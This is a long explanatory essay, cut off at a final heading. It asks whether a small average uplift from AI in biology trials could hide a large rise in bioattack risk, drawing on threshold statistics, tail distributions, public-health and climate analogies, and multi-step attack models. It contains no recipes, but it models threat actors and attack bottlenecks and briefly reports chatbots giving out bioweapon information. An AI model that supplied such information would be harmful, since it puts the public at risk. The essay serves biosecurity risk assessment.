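# Why a small average uplift from AI could still mean a large rise in bioattack risk

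## What is uplift, and what does the argument about small averages claim?

A biological attack, or bioattack, is the deliberate use of a disease-causing organism or a toxin to do harm. Such attacks are rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history. Many researchers now ask whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could make attacks more common by giving people knowledge and advice they lack. AI companies, governments and independent laboratories therefore try to measure this help, which they call uplift.

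So far, studies have found that AI gives small or uncertain help in laboratory work and more help on written tasks. Some biosecurity researchers find the laboratory results reassuring. Others think the average is the wrong measure, because the danger comes from a few people who are already close to success.

### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, similarly defines uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the gain in a non-expert's ability that comes from the model "relative to public tools alone". Someone with a search engine, textbooks and instructional videos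 already has a lot of help, and uplift is only what the model adds to it.

Some organisations define uplift differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift, the UK's AI Safety Institute defines it in terms of harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next. The word also implies improvement, whereas the neutral term, "treatment effect", can refer to a negative result.

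To measure uplift, researchers need a control group of people who attempt the same task without the model. In a randomised controlled trial, they assign volunteers to the AI group or the control group by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in access to AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this sort in a working laboratory, with 153 volunteers over eight weeks. Both groups had the internet, but the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of for the control group, including the AI summaries in search engines.

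Suppose that in a trial, 100 people attempt a task using only the internet and 10 succeed, while another 100 use the internet and an AI model and 14 succeed. There are three common ways to express this gap.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect, in percentage points | 14% − 10% | 4 points |
| Risk ratio | 14% ÷ 10% | 1.4 |
| Odds ratio | (14 ÷ 86) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) | about 1.47 |

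The average treatment effect is the difference between the mean outcomes of the two groups. The risk ratio is one group's success rate divided by the other's, where "risk" means the probability of the outcome. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's, where odds are successes divided by failures. The two ratios are nearly equal when success is rare and differ more as it becomes common.

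A risk ratio doesn't show the starting probability. If success rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1.4 in 1,000, the ratio would still be 1.4, but the difference would be 0.04 percentage points. A difference that sounds modest can also correspond to a large ratio. Luca Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, assumes that about 1% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering could make a virus in a laboratory today, and asks what would follow if AI raised that to 11%. That would be an increase of ten percentage points, with a risk ratio of 11.

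Published studies sometimes mix up these measures. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of written and computer-based problems, describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but their accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a risk ratio of roughly 3.4. The interval printed beside the 4.16 is an odds-ratio interval, so 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio too. The gain is large either way, but reading 4.16 as a ratio of success rates overstates it.

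Chance can also hide a real effect. If 10 of 100 people succeed without AI and 14 of 100 succeed with it, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 points worse to 13 points better. Researchers would call that a null result, meaning that they can't distinguish the difference from chance, not that they have shown there is none. A trial of this size would detect a real rise from 10% to 14% only about one time in seven. That probability is the trial's statistical power, and raising it to four in five would take roughly a thousand people in each group. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which came out of an attempt to design such a study, concludes that chasing statistical power makes no sense here and that a detailed description of how AI changes people's work is worth more than a yes or no.

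Even a perfectly precise average doesn't show who gained. The model may have helped four people in a hundred succeed and hindered nobody, or it may have helped ten and misled six who would have succeeded without it. Either way, 14 in a hundred succeed with the model and 10 without it, so a trial that puts each volunteer in only one group can't distinguish the two cases. Effects that differ from person to person are called heterogeneous, and the argument about small averages depends on them.

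### From intent to attack, and who might attempt it

Broadly, an attacker must form the intent, obtain materials, make the agent, put it into a usable form and release it, all without getting caught. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on that pathway and points to technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. Most trials test one or two parts of the pathway. Hong and colleagues, for instance, did not test acquiring materials or setting up a laboratory, and their volunteers worked with a harmless stand-in.

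Analysts sort possible attackers by skill, numbers and backing. Righetti's scale starts with one to five people who have at most an undergraduate degree. It then moves up to one to five people with relevant doctorates, groups with tens of specialists, and finally a world-class team that is probably backed by a state. His term "lone wolf" covers an individual or a group of up to five who take no direction from a terrorist organisation or a government, so it includes people of very different ability. One of his examples is Bruce Ivins, a highly skilled American biodefence researcher suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters.

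Ivins was also an insider, someone with legitimate access to a laboratory, and insiders need a separate category. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes what AI might add for each type of actor. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but they are still limited by their own expertise and practical skill. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can act on the same information. Insiders can get round verification and monitoring, which makes safeguards inside the model less useful against them. States already have so much capability that their relative gain may be small, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state programme has the specialists and advanced equipment to use it.

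AI companies build their safety rules around similar types of people. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) matches a novice with basic scientific training to the level that OpenAI calls "High" and Anthropic calls CB-1, and an expert team with laboratory access to the next level, "Critical" or CB-2. The lower threshold's focus on novices helps to explain why trials recruit beginners. Hong and colleagues accepted nobody with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and 81% of their volunteers were undergraduates. Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the relevant field.

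### The argument in five premises

The argument about small averages runs as follows.

1. An attack succeeds only if the attacker's ability is above a high threshold.
2. A few people who would want to attack lie just below that threshold.
3. A small general improvement, such as AI might bring, lifts some of those people over it.
4. One success could cause very large harm.
5. Trials of ordinary volunteers measure the average, and they contain few or no people of the kind that matters.

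Its proponents conclude from these premises that the risk could rise a lot even if the average uplift is small, or so small that a trial cannot distinguish it from zero.

Part of the argument is arithmetic. If ten people with the motive can already succeed and another ten fall just short, AI help that lets only the second ten succeed doubles the number of capable attackers, while the average ability of the whole population hardly changes. A trial would also probably miss such people. If one person in 10,000 is just below the threshold, a trial with 153 volunteers has about a 1.5% chance of including even one. If it did include one, and the model enabled that person to succeed, the success rate of an AI group of 77 would rise by 1.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

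The rest of the argument consists of claims about the world, and each could be false. There may be no single threshold, since the experts whom Righetti interviewed mostly described several imperfect barriers, none of which would stop every attempt by itself. Perhaps almost nobody just below the threshold wants to kill. A general improvement may not help with the particular obstacle that stops such people. The harm from one success depends on what the attacker releases and how far it spreads, and most past attacks have killed few people or none. Even the fifth premise is partly factual, since researchers could recruit more skilled volunteers.

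The "could" in the conclusion matters because the arithmetic shows only that a null average does not rule out a large rise in risk, which is no reason to believe that one has happened. Anyone who uses the arithmetic to argue that risk has risen sharply is also relying on the claims about the world, whether or not they mention them.

The argument also does not require that an AI-enabled bioattack has happened, and Transformer reported early in 2026 that none had. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has prominently warned of the danger, writes that attackers have already used language models, "just not with biology".

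### Who thinks the risk is serious, and who doubts it

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that AI will give malicious but "otherwise average" people the skills of a trained virologist. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has warned about the misuse of synthetic biology for years. He showed the New York Times conversations in which chatbots supplied information about biological weapons, as Gabriel Dance reported in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, proposes in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that US policy require independent evaluations of any model the government buys or deploys.

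None of this is quite the argument in the five premises. Amodei worries that AI will help people of ordinary ability so much that it breaks the current link between having the skill to attack and having too much to lose. He estimates that by mid-2025 models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in some relevant areas, but that is a ratio, and he does not compare the average effect with the effect on the few people helped most. He comes closest when he says that the motive to attack may be extremely rare but "only has to materialize once". Esvelt's examples concern what models will tell a user and have no bearing on how ability is distributed. Amodei and Esvelt at most imply that a small average might conceal decisive help to a few people.

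Others come closer to saying this. Righetti, who is also a senior author of the trial by Hong and colleagues, says the success of any novices at all should not be dismissed, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In the same article, Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests that people with advanced degrees in biology may gain more than beginners do. Her colleague Richard Moulange argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the field has concentrated on the wrong threat actors. Nelson and Moulange object to the choice of people studied, not to the use of an average, so a trial that recruited the right people could answer them and still report an average.

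Among the doubters, Peppin and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research and judged that the evidence did not support the popular concern, though they wrote before the large trials of 2026. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, says that producing a deadly agent is much harder than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University professor who has collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, argues that a user who needs the model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad.

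Of the objections, hers most directly challenges the third premise, since it gives a reason why help might not lift anyone over the threshold. It is strongest for true beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest that people with some expertise can question a model more precisely and catch its mistakes. If that is right, her paradox offers the least protection against people just below the threshold.

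## How does a small shift in average ability change the number of people above a high threshold?

A small uplift from AI can move many people over a threshold only if many are already just under it, so its effect depends on how ability varies from person to person. The simplest model is the normal curve, the symmetrical bell shape that fits adult height and many test scores fairly well. Most people are near the average, and the numbers thin out faster and faster farther from it.

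Ability here is measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, with the average at 0. On a normal curve, about 68% of people are within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% are within two. If an attempt succeeds only when the person's ability is above some level t, then about one person in 740 can succeed when t is 3, and about one in 31,600 when t is 4.

Next, suppose everyone gets the same small amount of help, worth 0.2 standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of that size small, although *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that Jacob Cohen, who set the convention, admitted that his cut-offs were arbitrary. *How big is the effect of spinal manipulation* compares an effect of this size to the difference in height between girls of 15 and 16. The invented trial in the previous section, where AI raised success from 10% to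 14%, also had an effect of this size. On a normal curve, 10% of people are more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean and 14% are more than 1.08 above it, a difference of 0.2.

### What a uniform shift does

Raising everyone's ability by 0.2 has the same effect on the count as lowering the threshold by 0.2, so the share above 4 after the shift equals the share above 3.8 before it.

| Threshold t | Above t before, per million | Above t after, per million | Extra people, per million | Multiplier |
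|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 579,260 | 79,260 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 158,655 | 211,855 | 53,200 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 22,750 | 35,930 | 13,180 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 2,555 | 1,205 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 32 | 72 | 41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 2.77 |

The multiplier grows with t because the higher the threshold, the more people there are just below it relative to the number already above it. At t = 0, about 79,000 people per million are within 0.2 below the threshold and half a million are above it, so a shift of 0.2 raises the number above it by 16%. At t = 4, 41 people per million are within 0.2 below the threshold and 32 are above it, so the same shift more than doubles the number above it.

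The formula for the normal curve gives the same result. The number of people at any level x is proportional to e^(−x²/2). After a shift of 0.2, it is proportional to e^(−(x − 0.2)²/2). Dividing the new number by the old gives e^(0.2x − 0.02), which is 2.18 at x = 4. This ratio rises with x, so the multiplier for everyone above 4 is larger, at 2.28. For a high threshold t, the multiplier is approximately e^(t × shift), which gives 2.23 at t = 4 and 2.72 at t = 5. The approximation is poor near the middle of the curve, where it gives 1.22 at t = 1 against a true value of 1.34.

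As the threshold rises, the multiplier grows but the absolute gain falls sharply. At t = 5, where the multiplier is largest, the shift adds only one person in every two million. Risk depends on the number of people who both want to attack and can succeed, so the multiplier alone is a poor guide to it. If 100,000 people had the motive and their ability followed this curve, the shift would raise the number above t = 4 from about 3 to about 7. At t = 5 it would raise the expected number from 0.03 to 0.08, so most likely nobody would be above the threshold before or after the shift.

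The same calculation gives a more moderate figure if, as Righetti assumes, 1% of science and engineering graduates could make a virus today. The threshold would then be 2.33 standard deviations above the graduate average, and a shift of 0.2 would raise that share to about 1.7%. His hypothetical rise to 11% would take a large shift, of 1.1 standard deviations.

In *When is a 'small effect' actually large and impactful?*, Carey, Ridler and colleagues used simulations to explain why clinicians struggled with demand from children during the COVID-19 pandemic while surveys found only "small" changes in average mental health. They found that a small shift in the average can mean a large change in the number of cases of anxiety and depression across a population. *Meaningful Associations Redux* adds that a small effect can also matter when the possible outcome is a catastrophe, such as death. One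 of its examples is aspirin, whose correlation with heart attack risk is only about 0.03. Researchers had measured the outcome that mattered in those cases, whereas estimates for bioattacks assume a normal curve in place of a measurement at the threshold.

### Why spread can matter more than the average

AI may also change how much people differ in ability. Suppose the average stays at 0 but the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.1. The share of people above 4 then equals the share of the original curve above 4 ÷ 1.1, or 3.64, so it rises from 32 to 138 people per million. That is a factor of 4.4, nearly twice the factor from shifting the average by 0.2. At a threshold of 5, the wider spread multiplies the share by 9.6 and the shift multiplies it by 2.8. The shift has the larger effect only at thresholds below 2.2.

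The more extreme an event is, the more a change in variability matters relative to a change in the mean. Katz and Brown showed this for climate in 1992, and *On the importance of changes in weather variability for changes in extremes* (2013), a blog post on weather statistics, explains it. On a normal curve, a very small rise in the standard deviation increases the share beyond a threshold t standard deviations above the mean by exactly t times as much as an equal rise in the mean. The effects are equal at t = 1, and at t = 4 the standard deviation matters four times as much.

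AI could widen the spread of ability even if its effects were unrelated to skill. If AI helped some people and misled others at random, with effects that averaged zero and had a standard deviation of about 0.46, total ability would have a standard deviation of 1.1, since 1² + 0.46² is about 1.1². Someone who starts at 3.5 and gains 0.7 crosses the threshold of 4, while someone who starts at 4.2 and loses 0.7 falls below it. There are about 15 times as many people at 3.5 as at 4.2, so far more people rise above the threshold than fall below it. Evidence that chatbots mislead many of their users would therefore not prove that fewer people can succeed.

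The mean and the spread can also increase together. *The Scientific Basis*, a report by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), illustrates the possibilities for temperature with three curves: one with a higher mean, one with a wider variance, and one with both. For ability, raising the mean by 0.2 and the standard deviation to 1.1 would increase the share above 4 from 32 to about 276 per million, or 8.7 times.

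### Other curves give other answers

These figures all assume a normal curve, but other bell-shaped curves can look much like it in the middle and differ greatly in the tail. For example, the logistic curve, also symmetrical, is hard to distinguish from a normal curve with the same standard deviation in a modest sample. Far from the average, however, the number of people on a logistic curve falls by the same proportion with every step outward, whereas on a normal curve it falls by a growing proportion. On a logistic curve, the ratio of people just below the threshold to people above it therefore levels off as the threshold rises, and a shift of 0.2 standard deviations never multiplies the share above any threshold by more than about 1.44.

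Heavier tails weaken the effect further. Suppose ability follows a power law, a pattern in which extreme cases are far more common than on a normal curve. For example, if the share of people above a high level falls with the cube of that level, one-eighth as many people are above 10 as above 5. A fixed shift then produces a smaller percentage increase in the number of people above a threshold as that threshold rises.

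| Threshold t | Normal curve | Logistic curve | Power law (cube) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.42 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 1.43 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.77 | 1.44 | 1.13 |

*Multiplier from a shift of 0.2 standard deviations*

A small multiplier can still add many people above the threshold, because a heavier tail has more people there to begin with. With a standard deviation of 1, the logistic curve has 706 people per million above 4, compared with 32 for the normal curve. The shift adds 308 per million on the logistic curve, more than seven times the 41 it adds on the normal curve. If ability had a heavy tail, many people could already succeed without AI, and something else, such as a lack of motive, would have to explain why attacks are rare.

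A fairer comparison of the three curves uses the same starting number and the same trial result for each. Suppose that, without AI, 32 people per million can do a much harder task than the one in the invented trial. The help given in that trial would raise that number to about 73 if ability follows a normal curve, to about 46 if it follows a logistic curve, and by less than one person per million if it follows a power law.

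The logistic figure comes from the trial's odds ratio of 1.47. A uniform shift on a logistic curve multiplies the odds of success by the same factor at every threshold, and when success is rare, that factor is almost equal to the risk ratio. Anyone who applies the trial's odds ratio to a much rarer event is therefore assuming a logistic tail, perhaps without realizing it.

The tail of the ability distribution can also be thinner than a normal curve's. A normal curve puts some fraction of people above any threshold, however high. But if ability has a ceiling slightly below the threshold, nobody can succeed at first, and a small shift can raise the number above zero. No multiplier can describe that change. People who fear that AI will make possible what no individual could do before have this sort of case in mind.

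Ability has no natural unit, so researchers could rescale laboratory skill to follow a normal curve, as test designers do with IQ scores. But they could then no longer assume that AI adds the same amount at every level. On a normal scale, the same shift in the logistic example raises ability by 0.23 for someone at the average but by only about 0.11 for someone near the threshold of 4. So a dispute about the shape of the tail is really a dispute about whether AI helps very able people as much as it helps ordinary ones.

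Climate statisticians have argued over similar choices. *Inferences on weather extremes and weather-related disasters* (Visser and Petersen, 2012) contrasts Wigley, who used linear trends and normal distributions, with Cooley, who used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a dataset. The National Academies' *Statistical Methods for Assessing Probabilities of Extreme Events* describes one method from this theory, which fits a separate curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to only the events beyond a high threshold. The curve's shape parameter determines whether the tail has an end point, thins out exponentially or follows a power law.

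To estimate the shape parameter for laboratory ability, researchers would need to observe many people far above the average, which nobody appears to have done. The uplift trials cannot supply this data because they have mostly recruited beginners. The multiplier of 2.3 therefore comes from the normal curve, not from observed data.

### When help is not the same for everyone

Suppose that AI raises the ability of everyone below the average by 0.4 and does nothing for anyone else. The population average rises by 0.2, as it did with the uniform shift. In a trial of a task that half of people can do, the success rate would rise from 50% to about 66%, roughly twice the gain from the uniform shift. But the number of people above t = 4 would not change. A trial could therefore find a large benefit even if AI does nothing for people near a high threshold. Tools that teach beginners what every expert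 already knows might well work this way.

The number of people above the threshold can also rise sharply while the average barely changes. If AI raises only those who are already above 3, and raises them by 1, everyone between 3 and 4 crosses the threshold. The number above it goes from 32 to 1,350 per million, 43 times as many, while the population average rises by little more than a thousandth of a standard deviation, which no feasible trial could detect. Cassidy Nelson has suggested that people with advanced degrees gain more than beginners, which would be an effect of this kind, though not necessarily one this extreme.

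Help can also change nothing because nobody is near the threshold. A smooth curve always has people just below any threshold, but real would-be attackers are few, so there may be nobody there. If 1,000 such people were drawn from the normal curve, a shift of 0.2 would raise the chance that at least one is above t = 4 from about 3% to 7%. Real attackers may also not resemble a random draw from any curve. If almost all of them are ordinary people near the average, and the rest are trained insiders who can already succeed, a small shift moves nobody over the threshold. Only historical evidence can show whether real attackers have come close to succeeding.

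### What public health data show

Epidemiologists have tested this reasoning on large populations. In 1985, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that doctors should ask what shifts the whole distribution of a disease risk, as well as why a particular patient falls ill. He compared the blood pressure of middle-aged men in two groups, Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Blood pressure varied by a similar proportion within each group, but the whole London distribution was higher, so high blood pressure was common among the Londoners and absent among the nomads.

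*The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (Rose and Day, 1990) compared the average of a measurement with the share of people above a fixed cut-off in 52 adult populations from 32 countries. The correlation, which would be 1 if the two moved together perfectly, was 0.85 for blood pressure, 0.94 for body mass index (weight relative to height), 0.97 for alcohol intake and 0.78 for sodium intake. Small shifts in the average appeared to have large effects. *Public mental health from an international perspective*, a review published in German, reports that in this analysis a cut in average alcohol intake of 15 millilitres a week was associated with considerably less problem drinking. *Obesity in Scotland* cites Rose's estimate that an average weight loss of one kilogram across a population could reduce obesity by a quarter.

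These results support the idea that an average can predict the number of people above a threshold, but only for thresholds that many people exceed. Rose and Day counted someone as obese at a body mass index of 30, which a large minority of adults in some countries exceed. That cutoff tests the calculation at around t = 1, where the predicted multiplier is 1.3 and barely depends on the choice of curve.

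Part of the correlation also arises because people above the cut-off count towards the average. *Correlation between mean body mass index in the population and prevalence*, a study of 26 Brazilian state capitals, found that average body mass index predicted how common obesity was there too. But when the researchers left obese people out of the average, the correlation became weak or vanished, except for a moderate one among women. They concluded that the distribution of body mass index had probably become more lopsided as well as shifting upwards.

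Other studies of body weight have also found that the curve changes shape. *Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women*, which covers 37 low- and middle-income countries, found that women who were already heavy gained most of the weight while thin women gained little. The average can understate the rise at the top. Among 19-year-old Korean men, mean body mass index rose by 0.041 a year between 2003 and 2017, according to *Trends in the association between body mass index and blood pressure*. The 95th percentile, the level that only one man in 20 exceeds, rose three times as fast, by 0.125 a year, while the 5th percentile fell slightly. Given such changes in shape, Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, questioned whether shifting the whole population was the best way to prevent obesity.

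Assuming that everyone gained the same amount of weight would therefore have underestimated the growth of the tail. This is a precedent for a change in the average understating the change in the tail, but it isn't evidence about whether AI helps strong scientists more than weak ones.

Another of Rose's ideas fits the argument about small averages less well. He said that when risk rises gradually, most cases come from the large group in the middle, not from the few at highest risk. *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high‐risk screening* found this pattern in dementia. It cites another paper in which 84% to 91% of later cases came from people whom four different risk scores had classed as normal.

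Something similar would hold for attacks if luck mattered as well as skill. Suppose that luck varies as much between attempts as ability does between people, and that an attempt succeeds when ability and luck add up to more than 4. About 0.23% of people would then succeed on a given attempt, and a shift of 0.2 in ability would raise that to 0.36%, multiplying it by about 1.5 instead of 2.3. Those who succeeded would have an average ability of about 2.2, which is roughly in the top 1 or 2% of the population instead of the top one in 30,000. Under this model, the group that matters would include more than the few people just below a sharp line, and a trial of graduate students might come fairly close to it.

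### What climate data show

Climate researchers study much rarer events, and a higher average can be enough to make some of them much more common. The IPCC has noted that raising average precipitation alone could turn a 100-year flood, which has a 1% chance of happening in any year, into a 25-year flood. On a normal curve, that would take a shift of almost 0.6 standard deviations, which is far from small. Claims Journal's *Once-in-50-Year Heat Waves Now Happening Every Decade* (2021) reported the IPCC's finding that once-in-50-year heat waves had become five times as frequent after slightly more than 1°C of warming. Heavy rain that used to happen once a decade had become only 1.3 times as likely.

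The European heat wave of 2003 is the best-known case in which a rise in the average seemed insufficient to explain an extreme event. Schär and colleagues calculated in 2004 that the heat wave would have been extremely unlikely if only the mean temperature had risen, and that a recent increase in variability could explain it. The 2013 blog post on weather variability, which discusses their work, offers another possible explanation, that summer temperatures may not follow a normal curve. It is very hard to distinguish a wider spread from a heavier tail using a single extreme event.

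Studies of longer records also disagree about how much greater variance contributed. Della-Marta and colleagues attributed to it about 25% of the increase in hot days in Western Europe over the last century, and about 40% in the central part of the region. Two other groups concluded that changes in the mean were the main cause of more frequent and longer heat waves. The blog post attributes the disagreement to differences in method and scale.

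Allan, Arias and colleagues explain in *Frequently Asked Questions*, part of the IPCC's more recent assessment, that how closely extremes follow the average depends on what is measured. Extreme heat usually follows the local average closely, but extreme rain often does not, and some places can expect heavier downpours despite less rain overall. Climate scientists understand why. Warmer air holds about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, which feeds heavy rain, while slower processes limit the growth of average rainfall worldwide to 2 or 3% per degree. To estimate a change in the tail from a change in the average with similar confidence, uplift researchers would need to know whether AI's help grows or shrinks as its user becomes more skilled.

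## Does help matter if it does not touch the step where attackers fail?

The calculations so far treat ability as one quantity and success as one threshold. A real attack has several steps that require different abilities, and AI may help a lot with one step and not at all with another. How much the help matters depends on how the steps combine.

### When every step must go right

In the simplest model, the chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. If an attempt has five necessary steps and the attacker has a 30% chance at each, the chance of getting through all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If AI makes success 1.2 times as likely at every step, each chance rises from 30% to 36%. The overall chance then rises to 0.60%, about 2.5 times what it was, because the gain compounds over the five steps.

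A trial could easily miss this. With 77 people in each group, about the size of the trial by Hong and colleagues, researchers would detect a true rise from 30% to 36% only about one time in eight. If they ran a separate trial of that size for each of the five steps, they would have a roughly even chance of getting a null result in all five.

The economist Michael Kremer made this reasoning famous in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), which tried to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because its O-rings, a type of seal, malfunctioned at the temperature on launch day. Kremer described production as a series of tasks, gave each a quality q between 0 and 1, and made output proportional to all the q's multiplied together. He notes that Stinchcombe and Harris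 had used a similar function in 1969.

In such a model, small differences in skill lead to large differences in output. With ten tasks, a team that scores 0.95 on each produces 60% of the maximum, while a team that scores 0.90 produces 35%.

Improving one task also helps more when the attacker is better at the others. Suppose AI raises an attacker's chance at one of five steps from 30% to 60%. That doubles anyone's overall chance. For someone with a 30% chance at each of the other four steps, the total goes from 0.24% to 0.49%. For someone with a 90% chance at each of the other four, it goes from about 20% to 39%, a gain 81 times as large. So help with a single step adds far more successes per person among people who are already good at the other steps, if any such people want to attack.

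Kremer's q can represent partial failure as well as total failure. A worker with a q of 0.95 may ruin the product one time in 20, or may always deliver it at 95% of its full value. Attacks can also partly fail. According to Transformer, the Aum Shinrikyo cult could have killed hundreds of people or more when it released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it bungled the release and killed 14. Help with a step like the release would increase the harm from an attack without changing the chance that one takes place.

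### Weakest links and substitutes

In the weakest-link model, an attacker's overall chance of success equals the chance at the worst step. An attacker with a 30% chance at each of five steps succeeds 30% of the time, and help with any step except the worst has no effect.

In the substitution model, strength in one place makes up for weakness in another. The simplest version averages the five strengths, so an improvement counts the same wherever it occurs. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on economic development, uses both substitution and complementarity. When inputs complement one another, a problem anywhere in the chain can cut output substantially, but when goods substitute easily for one another, output depends disproportionately on the most productive parts of the economy.

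Pure substitution cannot describe a whole attack, because skill at making an agent cannot compensate for never releasing it. It fits better within a single step, where an attacker can get the knowledge from training, a colleague, a textbook or an AI model, and needs only one source that is good enough. AI then adds little for people who already have a good source. Someone may also avoid a step by paying others to do it. According to Transformer, cloud laboratories, where robots run experiments to order, are starting to reduce the need for hands-on skill, though much of the work is still too complex to automate fully.

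### The step that decides the outcome

Suppose an attacker must complete five steps, with a 90% chance at each of the first four and a 1% chance at the fifth. The fifth step is the binding constraint, the one that most limits the chance of success. The attacker's overall chance is about 0.7%. A model that made the four easy steps certain would raise it to 1%, while a model that only raised the hard step from 1% to 5% would raise it to about 3.3%.

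| | Product | Weakest link | Substitution (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.66% | 1% | 72% |
| Four easy steps made certain | 1% (×1.5) | 1% (no change) | 80% (×1.1) |
| Hard step raised to 5% | 3.3% (×5) | 5% (×5) | 73% (×1.01) |

In the product model, if four steps each have a 90% chance of success and the fifth has a 1% chance, perfecting the first four raises the overall chance by only about half, while raising the fifth to 5% multiplies it by five. Doubling the chance at any step doubles the total, so the hard step matters most only because it has the most room to improve. A 90% chance can rise by a factor of at most 1.11, while a 1% chance can rise a hundredfold.

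Trials are better at detecting the less important gain. With 77 people in each group, researchers would detect the rise from 90% to 100% at one easy step about four times in five, but the rise from 1% to 5% only about one time in ten. A small uplift that looks like noise may therefore add much more risk than a large, statistically significant one.

How much a large uplift on the easier steps matters depends on the model. In both the product and the weakest-link model, the overall chance of success can't exceed the chance at the hardest step. Suppose AI raises four steps from 50% to 100% while the fifth stays at one in 1,000. In the weakest-link model, the overall chance doesn't change. In the product model, it rises sixteenfold, from one in 16,000 to one in 1,000, and more help with those four steps can't raise it further. A sixteenfold rise still matters if the attack could kill millions.

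The models also give different results when help does reach the worst step. If two steps have a 1% and a 2% chance of success and the rest have 90%, raising the 1% step to 100% multiplies the overall chance of success by 100 in the product model. In the weakest-link model, the same change only doubles the overall chance, because the 2% step becomes the new limit.

Evaluators therefore need to know which steps they have left out, since a null result at one step is no evidence about a step that nobody tested. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that the operational side of an attack is less well understood than design and production, which most evaluations test. Steph Guerra of RAND says end-to-end risk is very hard to test, so researchers rely on "snapshots" of particular parts.

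### When the same people succeed at every step

The product model assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next. Kremer likewise assumed that workers make mistakes independently. But a lone attacker brings the same intelligence, patience and money to every step.

Suppose again that 30% of people succeed at each of five steps. This time, one person in ten is highly capable and has a 90% chance at every step, while the other nine have a chance of about 23%. The average at each step is still 30%, but about 6% of people now get through all five, about 25 times the 0.24% that comes from multiplying the averages. The capable tenth make up 99% of those who succeed.

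This correlation also shrinks the gain from AI. If AI makes everyone 1.2 times as likely to succeed at each step, up to a maximum of 100%, the share who complete all five rises from 6% to about 10%, a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.5. In the extreme case, the same 30% of people succeed at every step, so 30% succeed overall. The 1.2-fold gain then raises this to 36%, and the product model reduces to the weakest-link model.

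The abilities can also be negatively correlated. If people who are good at laboratory work tend to be bad at avoiding attention, fewer people complete every step than multiplying the success rates would predict, and possibly none do. Researchers therefore cannot estimate the chance of an attack by testing each step separately and multiplying the results. They would have to follow the same people through all the steps, or at least know how strongly the abilities are correlated.

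The normal-curve calculation in the previous section has the same problem. Suppose an attack takes two abilities, each with a threshold 3 standard deviations above the average. If the abilities are unrelated, about one person in 550,000 exceeds both thresholds. Raising one ability by 0.2 standard deviations multiplies that number by 1.9, and raising both multiplies it by 3.6. But if people who are good at one are always equally good at the other, one person in 740 exceeds both. Raising only one ability then adds nobody, because everyone just below one threshold is also just below the other. So AI can make someone capable of the attack only if it helps with every ability that the person lacks.

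A step with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. The step where attackers fail is therefore more likely to be one that allows a single attempt, or risks discovery each time, than one a person can repeat cheaply and in private. In one version of Kremer's model, workers produce in stages and can spot a mistake before anyone wastes more work on the item. He gives the example of Rembrandt's workshop, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and the master added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. A late mistake wastes more work than an early one. For an attacker, advice that explains an early failure might make the next try more likely to succeed, but someone who lacks a basic skill may fail 50 times for the same reason.

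### Which attackers get through the chain

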